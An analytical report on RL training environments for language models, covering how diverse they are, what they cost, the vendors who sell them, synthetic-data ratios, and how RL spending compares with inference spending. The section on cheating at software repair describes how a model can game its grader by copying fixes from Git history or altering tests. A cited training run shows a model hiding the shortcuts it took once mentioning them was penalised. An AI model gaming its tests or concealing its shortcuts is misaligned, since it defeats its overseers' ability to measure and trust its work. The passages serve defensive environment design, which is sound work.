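The average advantage shrinks by almost two thirds from the smallest model to the largest. On ASTRA-Bench, the largest model scored 80.2% before this training and 79.3% after training on the better mix. A strong model may already have most of the skills that training on simple synthetic apps can develop, so a frontier lab would probably need environments that are difficult as well as different.

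Frontier training is also much larger in scale. He and colleagues' software rollouts averaged about 11,000 tokens, while Xiaomi's for *MiMo-V2.6* averaged 110,000 to 150,000. All the runs behind He and colleagues' recipe took about 5,000 GPU-hours, or $12,500 at the rate they use. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for the largest version of its model, which has about a trillion parameters. Over that run, the model's score on a software benchmark rose from 58.4% to 72.6%. The training mixed many environments and harnesses, but Xiaomi also used very large batches and more elaborate grading, so the improvement can't be credited to variety alone.

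The direction of the effect seems likely to carry over, because a model of any size can learn habits that work in only one environment, though the size of the effect may differ. A lab that already has thousands of environments would need tens of thousands for its next tenfold increase, and most of those would have to be new worlds to bring the larger gain.

### No comparison with inference

Neither He and colleagues nor Szot and colleagues varied how much inference compute the trained model could use, so their results can't show whether a developer should spend the next dollar on environments or on inference. The gains from variety aren't obviously larger than those from more inference. In He and colleagues' software test, training on eight repositories instead of one raised success from 18.0% to 26.1%. With two independent attempts, the model trained on one repository would succeed at least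 once 1 − 0.82² = 33% of the time. That is a best case, and the second attempt doubles the cost of every use.

Variety might also change how much a model gains from inference. A model that has practised in many apps may be better at exploring an unfamiliar one, and so make better use of 500 steps than a model that has practised in only a few. In that case, a comparison at one fixed step limit would understate the value of varied training. Alternatively, varied training might help the model find the right tool immediately, and its advantage would then shrink as the limit rose. Running a sample of SynthAPI's 849 models on AppWorld with limits of, say, 10, 50 and 250 steps could settle this with fairly little compute.

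## Whether good environments can be built fast enough

The models that He and colleagues trained gained most from new worlds, such as another app or code repository. New worlds are also the hardest part of an environment to make. Environments were already in short supply at the start of 2026. The founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that its revenue was limited by the difficulty of making more tasks at the quality labs required.

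### Building one environment

Before a lab can train a model to manage customer records in a program like Salesforce, the environment's builder has to copy the program. Kourabi and Patel report that some vendors hire overseas developers to rebuild the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash. Many copies turn out badly. A researcher at one lab complained to Barber and Denain that people have an AI throw together a buggy website that is useless for training. If a copy's save button fails half the time, a model may learn to press it repeatedly, which doesn't help in the real program.

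Some builders wrap existing software instead of copying it. The company HUD makes tools that put a program such as a browser or spreadsheet into a container, an isolated package that a lab can run many copies of at once. A second layer turns the model's output into clicks and keystrokes and returns the result. This works only for software the builder can run on its own machines.

The copy also needs data. Real customer records contain duplicates, old addresses and notes that only make sense to the person who wrote them, and a model that trains on tidy records won't learn to deal with them. One source is other companies' files. Constantin (2026) reports in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* that micro1, an AI training company, buys operating procedures, project histories and records of how teams make decisions. It removes identifying details and builds environments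 from what is left. It may also rewrite some of the data to match the original records less closely, though this could remove some of the oddities that made the data worth buying.

Next, someone who knows the work writes the tasks. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Plato, a San Francisco start-up, pays professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations. One task might be to merge two customer records for the same person without losing any open orders. The writer also has to know roughly what current models can do. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought a very heavy user of Claude Code might judge this better than an AI researcher.

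The grader for this task can check that one entry remains and that all the orders belong to it. It also has to check that nothing else in the database changed, because otherwise a model could damage other customers' records and still get full marks. Work without a definite result, such as a sales proposal, needs a marking scheme for a second model to apply. At the start of 2026, people still wrote most of these schemes, although a few companies had begun to generate them with models.

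The builder then runs models on the task many times and reads the successful attempts, because some high scores come from faults in the grader. Each fault requires another round of changes and tests.

Later environments can reuse much of this work. Kourabi and Patel describe how a lab can combine copies of a chat program, a browser and a code editor into one software job, in which a colleague sends a message halfway through asking for a different feature.

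### What an environment costs

In January 2026, a simple website copy cost about $20,000, while one person told Barber and Denain that a good copy of a complex product such as Slack cost around $300,000. Tasks cost extra, most of them $200 to $2,000 each. The table uses $1,000 per task and adds each task's share of the copy's cost.

| Environment | Cost per task with 100 tasks | Cost per task with 500 tasks |
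|---|---|---|
| Simple website ($20,000) | $1,200 | $1,040 |
| Complex product ($300,000) | $4,000 | $1,600 |

When an environment copies a simple website, nearly all of the money goes on creating tasks. Copying a complex product is expensive per task unless the copy supports several hundred tasks, but even $4,000 per task is not out of proportion to the $2,400 that Mechanize's founders expected a lab to spend on compute for each one.

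A researcher at a smaller lab mentioned contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. At the usual task prices, that would buy between 150 and 2,500 tasks. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much, presumably because the vendor gives up sales to other labs. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic works with more than a dozen vendors and often signs an exclusive contract as a new vendor's first customer. They think Anthropic wants enough competition between vendors to bring prices down.

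The newest prices are for company records, the raw material for realistic environments. In October 2026, micro1 announced it would spend $1 billion on such data over 12 months, with capital from Citi and Hercules Capital. Constantin reports that payments start at more than $100,000 per company and exceed $1 million for highly unusual data. Even if every company received the lowest payment, the money would cover fewer than 10,000 companies. That would still be far more new worlds than the 11 repositories He and colleagues used in their software experiments.

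In September, micro1 offered $12.5 million for the records of Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt carrier, to beat a bid from Google, according to *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid* (Shao, 2026). That is about 40 times the price of the Slack copy. The two prices aren't directly comparable, because an airline's records could support many environments, but they suggest that records of how an organisation actually works can now cost much more than a copy of its software.

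### How much labs spend

The widely quoted $1 billion is only what Anthropic planned to spend, as *The Information* reported in September 2025, in a year that has now ended. A Chinese-language news report, 張 (2026), *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元*, cites a more recent estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that each frontier lab spends about $1 billion a year on human training data. That matches Handshake's estimate, which also covers more than environments.

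For OpenAI, $1 billion would be about 5% of its projected 2026 spending on research and development compute. Kourabi and Patel believe OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic and many other labs, so its share may be higher. They also report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million, so a lab could buy many more without raising its total spending much.

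Vendors have also grown quickly. Snorkel AI, which used to sell software tools, now supplies finished datasets and RL environments. By its own figures, reported by 張, its annualised revenue rose from about $20 million to more than $350 million in a year. It then raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). Bespoke Labs, a smaller company, raised $40 million, partly from insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

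If Snorkel sold only tasks, at $1,000 each, $350 million would be 350,000 tasks a year. It also sells other data, so the true number is lower, but growth on this scale strongly suggests that at least one company can expand production quickly. Revenue is much weaker evidence of quality, which worried most of the people who spoke to Barber and Denain.

One founder said that experts aren't very hard to find, but managing them and checking their work is. For example, contractors may secretly use a language model to write the tasks they are paid to write. The lab then pays expert prices for material it could have generated itself, unless someone who knows the field well enough notices.

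Labs have tried to make environments easier to build. Anthropic requires vendors in most fields to use particular sandbox frameworks, and OpenAI is building its own human data team, which also lets it avoid paying vendors' profit margins. Google already owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, so it doesn't need to copy them, and its product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. Kourabi and Patel think internal politics is a large part of why Google hadn't used this advantage more. Other labs can get some of the same knowledge through partnerships, such as Anthropic's with Benchling, which makes software for biologists.

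### How a model can cheat on a software repair

The calendar program that skips 29 February also illustrates reward hacking. The builder sets the project back to the day before its programmers fixed the bug and asks the model to repair it. But Git, the program that stores the project's versions, may still contain the later ones. If so, the model can list them, find one with a description like "fix leap years", and copy the change. The tests then pass, and the grader gives this attempt the same score as an honest repair.

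GRPO then makes the model more likely to search through later versions on the next task, because the copied repair gets an advantage of +2.65 if the other seven attempts in the group were honest and failed. The effect is strongest on hard tasks, where few honest attempts succeed. As the model copies more often, the pass rate rises, and the lab may retire the task as too easy although the model still can't solve it without copying.

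The builder can delete the later versions and cut off internet access so that the model can't look up the repair. The model could still change the tests or write code that works only for the dates the tests use. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered protection against reward hacking the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become better at avoiding such hacking over the previous year.

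Another option is to grade the method as well as the result. Stanciuc reports that Plato says it does this and checks whether the agent followed the rules. For the calendar task, a grader could read the list of commands and fail any attempt that opened a later version. But programmers often read a project's earlier versions to find out why someone wrote a line of code, so a grader that penalized every look at the history would also penalize good work.

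Google cites one of its training runs as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, though penalising any mention of a shortcut may seem simpler. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes the run, in which Google penalised such mentions by accident. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall in open discussion therefore doesn't show that the model took fewer shortcuts, and it leaves developers with less evidence of the ones it does take.

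### Setting the difficulty

GRPO needs groups of rollouts that contain both successes and failures. The table gives the chance of getting such a group, assuming that scores are pass or fail and the attempts are independent.

| Pass rate | Mixed results in a group of 8 | Mixed results in a group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 27% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 30% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 70% | 94% | almost 100% |
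| 98% | 15% | 73% |

Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task with a true pass rate of 2% has a 27% chance of being rejected because it produces no success in 64 attempts. With 128 attempts, that chance falls to about 8%.

If a model never succeeds at a task, the task may be hard or impossible. The builder can find out which by asking a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested keeping some solvable tasks with a pass rate of 0% alongside others at 5% and 30%, because training on the easier tasks can improve the model enough for it to learn from the hardest ones.

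At the other end, a lab might discard a task once the model passes it around 70% of the time, because a harder task leaves the model more to learn. The discarded task would still produce a signal, since 94% of groups of eight attempts have mixed results at that pass rate.

The right difficulty therefore changes with every model. A task that is nearly impossible for one version may be too easy for the next, so the lab has to keep buying or making new tasks. The copied software lasts longer, but builders have to update it when the original changes, or the model will train on outdated screens. Old tasks can still be useful outside RL. Kourabi and Patel report that labs save the rollouts and use them in mid-training.

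### Making tasks from existing code

This work is easiest to automate for coding, because programmers have already described millions of problems, solved them and often written tests. Kourabi and Patel give the example of SWE-rebench, a collection of software tasks. Its pipeline starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from about 30,000 GitHub projects and keeps those that were accepted, come with a good description of the problem, and add or modify tests.

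A language model then reads the project's files and writes instructions for installing it. The pipeline follows these instructions in a container and runs the tests before and after the original programmer's repair. A task is valid if

- at least one test fails before the repair
- every test that failed passes afterwards
- every test that passed before still passes.

Only 4.7% of the original code changes become tasks. This low yield limits how far a lab can expand the method, because the supply of well-documented changes with tests grows only as fast as programmers write them.

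SWE-smith gets around this by starting with working code and breaking it. A model may add a subtle mistake to a function or undo an old repair. Simple programs can also remove a loop or swap the two branches of a condition, and the pipeline can combine several small bugs into a harder one. It keeps a bug only if the bug makes at least one existing test fail. One project can supply many tasks this way, though the bugs may be less like the mistakes people make. Private code is useful for both methods, and Kourabi and Patel believe buyers have acquired failed start-ups just for their code.

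These checks are good at removing broken tasks, because they confirm that a correct solution exists and that the grader distinguishes it from the starting code. But an environment can pass every check even if its grader accepts bad solutions or cheats, its instructions omit something the tests require, or its Git history contains the repair.

### Making environments from websites and descriptions

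Automatic copying is harder for websites. Anyone can see a shop's pages, but not its database or its rules for stock, refunds and discounts, so a builder has to guess those parts. A generated copy therefore needs tests of how it behaves as well as how it looks. For example, an item in the basket should still be there after a reload, and an order should reduce the stock. Some companies also restrict access. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site, and Google has tightened limits on automated access to products such as Gmail, which makes them harder for other companies to copy.

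Other systems invent an environment from a short description, so they have no original to match. SynthAPI does this for everyday apps, and its check is similar to the one for code. The grader has to reject the starting database and accept the one a worked solution produces. AWM, one of the generators that He and colleagues tested, also writes its environments as code, which makes them more consistent because a database records every change.

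GenEnv has a model simulate the environment and makes the tasks harder as the agent improves. This could save a lot of work setting difficulty by hand. But a simulated calendar may show a meeting that the agent cancelled 30 steps earlier, because no database records the cancellation.

### How much generated data a lab can use

He and colleagues measured how much this generated material is worth. They describe a mixture of real and synthetic data as

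effective amount = real amount + κ × synthetic amount

where κ (kappa) is the value of one synthetic unit compared with a real one. At κ = 0.71, a lab with 1,000 real environments and 1,000 synthetic ones has the equivalent of 1,710 real environments.

They also looked for the point at which too much synthetic data does harm. Their critical ratio is the number of synthetic units per real unit at which the success rate, after peaking, has fallen to 5% below the result with real data alone. If real data alone gives 40%, the critical ratio is where the model scores 38%. The table gives one generator for each kind of data.

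| Synthetic data | Generator | κ with equal amounts | Critical ratio | Cost of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | AWM | 0.71 | 9.4 | $4.10 |
| Tasks | AutoPlay | 0.54 | 3.4 | $0.18 |
| Rollouts | SWiRL | 0.34 | 1.4 | $0.02 |

At these ratios, synthetic data makes up 90% of the environments, 77% of the tasks and 58% of the rollouts. The ratio for tasks is slightly uncertain because the paper also gives 3.1 for AutoPlay, but the order of the three is clear.

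Their explanation is that outside checks limit how far generated data can drift from reality. An interpreter runs a coded environment at every step, so many mistakes show up immediately. Generated tasks have a weaker check, whether a program can verify the result. Rollouts that a model generates for its own training repeat and amplify its existing habits. The other environment generators fit this explanation fairly well. GenEnv has a critical ratio of 8.1. DreamGym, which generates environments and rollouts together, has a ratio of 6.2.

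The two measures are hard to reconcile. To estimate κ, He and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed and replaced real units with synthetic ones. With κ at 0.71, replacing half of the real environments would leave the equivalent of about 86% of the original number, so results should get worse from the start. Yet they describe synthetic environments as a net benefit up to a ratio of about nine. That would make sense if the synthetic environments were added to a fixed set of real ones. A lab needs to know whether the ratio describes adding or replacing, because supplementing real environments is much safer than replacing them.

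On the more favourable reading, a lab with 1,000 real environments could add up to 9,400 synthetic ones before it did noticeably worse than with the real ones alone. The best number would be lower, because performance peaks before the critical ratio. At $4.10 each, 9,400 would cost about $38,500, less than the price of two website copies. Even at $11.80 each, the highest cost He and colleagues measured after including failures and delays, they would cost about $111,000.

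Generation is therefore cheap enough, and the number of real environments becomes the limit. Models can multiply the value of what people build, but once a lab reaches the best mixture of real and generated environments, it would still need about ten times as many real ones to have ten times as many in total. The experiments used small models and at most a few hundred environments, and better generators may well raise the ratio of generated environments to real ones. Alex Ratner, the chief executive of Snorkel, also expects a mixture of human work and automation, which his company sells. According to 張, he told Reuters that all the data labs use will involve people for the foreseeable future and will also need synthetic and automated methods.

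### How quickly a lab can use up its tasks

Developers that release their models' weights tend to publish more about training. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub for V3.2, and Kourabi and Patel report that the infrastructure behind Kimi can run more than 10,000 environments at once. They give no number for the commercial environments they think helped GLM-4.6.

A collection of tasks that takes months to build may last only days or weeks in training. The average rollout in Du and colleagues' software experiment took 920 seconds. At that speed, 10,000 environments running at once would complete about 39,000 rollouts an hour, if there were enough chips to run the model. A lab could then make 64 attempts at each of DeepSeek's 24,667 tasks in about 40 hours. Harder tasks take longer and labs repeat tasks, so a collection can last longer than this.

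RL budgets also had plenty of room to grow. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Alibaba used only about 5% as much compute for all post-training of its Qwen models as for pretraining. They put Google's figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro at probably less than 5%. The figure for DeepSeek's R1-Zero was 3.75%, though xAI's chart for Grok 4 showed about as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

A developer that went from 5% to equal amounts would use 20 times as much compute for RL. It is much less certain how many more tasks it would need. If the number of tasks had to grow in proportion, a collection the size of DeepSeek's would grow to about 490,000 tasks, which would cost $490 million at $1,000 each. Under the recipe He and colleagues propose, the developer would need only 2.2 times as many tasks, or about 55,000, which would cost $55 million. A leading lab could afford either, since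 it may already spend about $1 billion a year on human data.

Checking the tasks could be harder than paying for them. If a reviewer needs two hours for each, 490,000 tasks would take about 490 people a full year. Existing tests can handle part of the checking for coding tasks. For accounting, law or medicine, the lab would need reviewers who know the field well enough to spot a wrong answer that looks right.

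## One-off training costs against costs paid at every use

A lab pays for RL, and for the environments it uses, before it releases a model. The bill is the same whether people then ask the model a thousand questions or a trillion. Longer reasoning adds to the cost of every question. Over a model's life,

total compute = training compute + (number of uses × compute per use)

For a model with hundreds of millions of users, a small saving per use can add up to more than the cost of a very large training run. If someone needs to solve a problem only once, running an existing model for longer usually makes more sense.

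### The break-even point

Ord's charts imply that ten times more RL brings about the same gain as three times more tokens per use. Let R be the lab's present RL compute, and I the inference compute it will use over the model's life with answers of the present length. Ten times more RL adds 9R, once. Three times more tokens adds 2I. More RL is therefore cheaper when

9R < 2I, or I > 4.5R

The table sets pretraining compute at 100 units. Its last column shows how long OpenAI would have taken to reach the break-even point at its 2024 rate of spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's final training runs cost about $500 million, which the table uses as the cost of pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024.

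| RL compute now | Added cost of ten times more RL | Lifetime inference at break-even | Time at OpenAI's 2024 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.5 | 5 days |
| 10 | 90 | 45 | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 100 | 900 | 450 | 15 months |

Scaling up RL was an easy decision for any company with a popular product when RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, scaling it up further is worthwhile only if the model stays in heavy use for more than a year.

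The break-even ratio of 4.5 depends on how many times more inference tokens it takes to match the gain from ten times more RL, which is uncertain. If better training methods have raised that number to ten, break-even falls to I = R. If it is only 1.5, break-even rises to I = 18R.

### Environments, experiments and short-lived models

A larger RL run usually needs new environments too. If they cost E and the lab uses them for m models, more RL is cheaper when

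9R + E/m < 2I

Two hypothetical examples show how much this matters. A large developer that now spends $500 million on RL would need $1 billion of new environments, while a small one that spends $5 million would need $50 million.

| Lifetime inference at break-even | No new environments | Environments used for one model | Environments shared by four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $2.25 billion | $2.75 billion | $2.38 billion |
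| Small developer | $22.5 million | $47.5 million | $28.8 million |

Environments barely change the decision for the large developer, but they double the small one's break-even point unless it can reuse them.

Experiments could add more to the cost of RL than environments do. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The rest went on work such as trial runs, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. If every dollar of extra RL required nine dollars of extra experiments, ten times more RL would cost about 90R and break-even would be at I = 45R. This is close to a worst case, because a lab can test most ideas at small scale and doesn't have to repeat every experiment when it enlarges the final run.

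The short commercial life of a model also weakens the case for spending on training. If customers abandon a model after three months, roughly the present gap between releases, it does a quarter of the inference of one they use at the same rate for a year, so the lab can justify only a quarter as much RL. The one-off cost of training then recurs with each release, although the lab can reuse environments and saved rollouts for later models.

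Rivals can further shorten the useful life of an investment by training on a leading model's output. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. A rival that copies some of the gain cheaply can charge less for it than the company that paid for the original training.

### When training changes the cost of each use

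So far the calculation assumes that RL leaves the length of answers unchanged. If answers become g times as long, more RL costs 9R + (g − 1)I, and it is cheaper than tripling the tokens when

I > 9R ÷ (3 − g)

| Answer length after more RL | Lifetime inference above which RL is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 0.8 times | 4.1R |
| Unchanged | 4.5R |
| 2 times | 9R |
| 2.5 times | 18R |
| 3 times or more | never |

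In Du and colleagues' software experiment, the average rollout grew to 2.1 times its original length. With that much growth, break-even would be at about 10R. Some of RL's apparent advantage as a one-off cost therefore disappears if its gains come with longer answers, and R1's answers grew far more than threefold during training. (The table compares equal gains, so it doesn't apply where RL makes a model able to do work it couldn't do before at any length.)

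Developers can train models to give shorter answers, for example with a length penalty like Cursor's. They can also cut the cost of use through distillation, which trains a cheaper model to imitate a more expensive one. If RL doubles the length of answers and the distilled model costs half as much per token, each use costs the same as before RL. The distilled model may lose some of the gain from RL, though, and distillation adds its own training cost.

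### Cheaper tokens later

A lab buys RL compute at today's prices but buys most inference later, when it may be cheaper. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites estimates that the price of a fixed level of capability falls about tenfold or thirteenfold a year. If prices fall tenfold a year, a user who triples the tokens per task would be back to the original cost per task in about six months. If they fall fivefold, the low end of Epoch AI's range, it would take about eight months.

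Falling inference prices make the case for inference look stronger than it is, because part of the fall comes from newer models that do the same work with fewer or cheaper tokens, and someone had to pay to train those models. A lab that stopped training and waited for inference to get cheaper would miss that part of the fall.

Better hardware gives inference a clearer advantage. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times while the chips' raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The same raw capacity therefore supports about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. RL gets some of this benefit because its rollouts are also agent runs, but its weight updates may gain less.

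Meanwhile, a chip shortage has pushed prices up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of a graphics chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that total spending keeps climbing even as chips and software become more efficient, because usage grows faster than costs fall. If cheaper tokens lead people to use models much more, I rises and the case for training gets stronger again.

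### What users will pay

The sum above combines costs that the lab and its customers often split. The lab pays for RL, while businesses that buy tokens pay for longer reasoning, on which the lab makes a profit. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, puts the cost of compute at $10–15 million per megawatt and Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt. At that margin, a lab would have a financial incentive to sell three times as many tokens, even when more RL would cost the lab and its customers less in total.

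With a fixed subscription, the lab pays for extra tokens out of its margin. More subscribers don't help, because each one adds to the inference bill. Kim (2026) describes plans that range from free to over $200 a month, and heavy users who reach their limits after a few prompts. The top plans cost about ten times the usual $20, so their price covers roughly one tenfold increase in inference. That agrees with Ord's guess that most consumers would spend no more than about $10 a day.

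Businesses can spend much more on inference when the work is valuable. If tripling the tokens raises the cost of a task from $1 to $3 and its chance of success from 60% to 70%, the user pays $2 for a 10-percentage-point increase. The extra spending is justified if a success is worth more than $20. A correct legal filing is easily worth that much, but a slightly better holiday itinerary may not be.

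Dylan Patel gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm with an exclusive contract for an ultrafast version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. He says the firm makes far more from the tokens it buys than AI companies make from selling them. Jane Street sponsors the podcast. Its contract also shows that it will pay for speed rather than for longer reasoning, though a trading firm would plausibly pay for either.

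These differences favour inference because users can apply it selectively. If only a tenth of a lab's inference goes on work that justifies three times the tokens, the extra inference is 0.2I instead of 2I, and break-even rises from 4.5R to 45R. RL also improves the other nine tenths of the work, so a fair break-even figure is somewhere between the two.

### How labs divide their compute

Companies rarely publish how their spending is split between developing models and serving them. The table's figures for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai come from Epoch AI, which drew on press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for the other two, both Chinese developers. The 2024 figures for OpenAI are based on Denain and Wu's estimate. The 2025 row for OpenAI is approximate because it comes from subtracting a projected $9 billion of R&D compute from reported cloud computing spending of $16 billion.

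| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion | about $7 billion | 44% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) cites a larger R&D figure from OpenAI's audited accounts, about $19 billion for 2025, which presumably includes salaries and other non-compute costs.

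The low shares for MiniMax and Z.ai partly reflect their small revenues. Both companies also publish most of their models, so others can run them on their own machines. The cost of that inference doesn't appear in the developers' accounts, but it is part of the models' total cost to society.

Dylan Patel estimates that a leading lab's compute in 2026 is split 50% to research, 10% to development (producing the models the lab will release) and 40% to inference. RL for a released model is therefore only part of that 10%, and a lab could increase it several-fold by running fewer research experiments, without taking compute away from inference.

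The categories describe what the compute is for, so "research" includes a lot of inference, such as RL rollouts and AI agents that write code for researchers. Epoch AI estimates in *Data Insights* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month.

Dylan Patel expects labs to devote a smaller share of their compute to serving customers. As models earn more per megawatt, he thinks labs will put the profits into research, because a better model is worth more to them than immediate sales. His host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that shareholders would accept this. At $100 billion of revenue per gigawatt each year, a lab with 20 gigawatts could give up $200 billion a year by moving 10% of its compute from customers to training.

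Dylan Patel believes the shift has already begun at Anthropic, because the company keeps adding compute while its monthly revenue gains have levelled off. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second.

But $5 billion of that was for short-term commitments at much higher prices than Anthropic pays under long contracts, which could explain the rise even if the company hasn't changed how it uses the chips. The share also hasn't risen steadily. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), it was 55% over the first half of the year, so it must have been higher in the first quarter.

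### The break-even point for Anthropic

For a leading lab, a rough estimate of I is $7.9 billion, assuming that 40% of the $9.9 billion went on serving customers and that a generation of models lasts six months. Ten times more RL would then be cheaper than three times more tokens if the lab's present RL costs less than about $1.8 billion.

Dylan Patel says pretraining Anthropic's Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, which would cost at most $500 million at his prices. He thinks RL used less power at any one time, though it may have run for longer. The table starts from an RL cost of $500 million.

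| Step | Added cost |
|---|---|
| Three times more tokens for every use | $15.8 billion |
| RL from $500 million to $5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| RL from $5 billion to $50 billion | $45 billion |

The first tenfold increase in RL costs much less than tripling the tokens, but the second costs nearly three times as much as tripling them. This fits Ord's later forecast that one or two more jumps would be affordable. The second increase could become the cheaper option if use grows. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's current spending at close to $40 billion a year. If spending on inference also grew fourfold over the next year, tripling the tokens would then cost about $63 billion, compared with $45 billion for the second RL increase.

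Besides cost, inference is limited by how much compute a lab has. A lab that uses 40% of its compute to serve customers can't triple the tokens for all of them, because that would take 120% of its compute. It has to ration long reasoning by price or usage limits, or wait for more chips. RL has practical limits too. Dylan Patel points out that coordinating one training run across several sites is hard, and that generating more rollouts doesn't necessarily make a model better.

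### A proof that used 130 billion tokens

OpenAI's 10,000-agent run on a Millennium Prize Problem, which Noam Brown described, is about as far from everyday use as inference gets. The model had no public price, but at the $15 per million tokens that Mechanize's founders used for Grok 4, the run's 130 billion tokens would cost

130,000 million-token units × $15 = $1.95 million

At five times that price, it would cost almost $10 million. The Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize for solving each of these problems might not cover that. But a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for decades is presumably worth far more than the prize to mathematics and to OpenAI's reputation.

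The number of uses in the formula at the start of this section is one, because anyone can read the proof and nobody has to pay for it again. With I at $1.95 million, ten times more RL would be cheaper only if present RL cost less than about $430,000. For a lab that spends $500 million on RL, the extra training would recover its cost only after about 1,150 problems of this size.

Proofs also suit heavy inference because people or software can check them, so one correct proof among thousands of failed attempts is enough.
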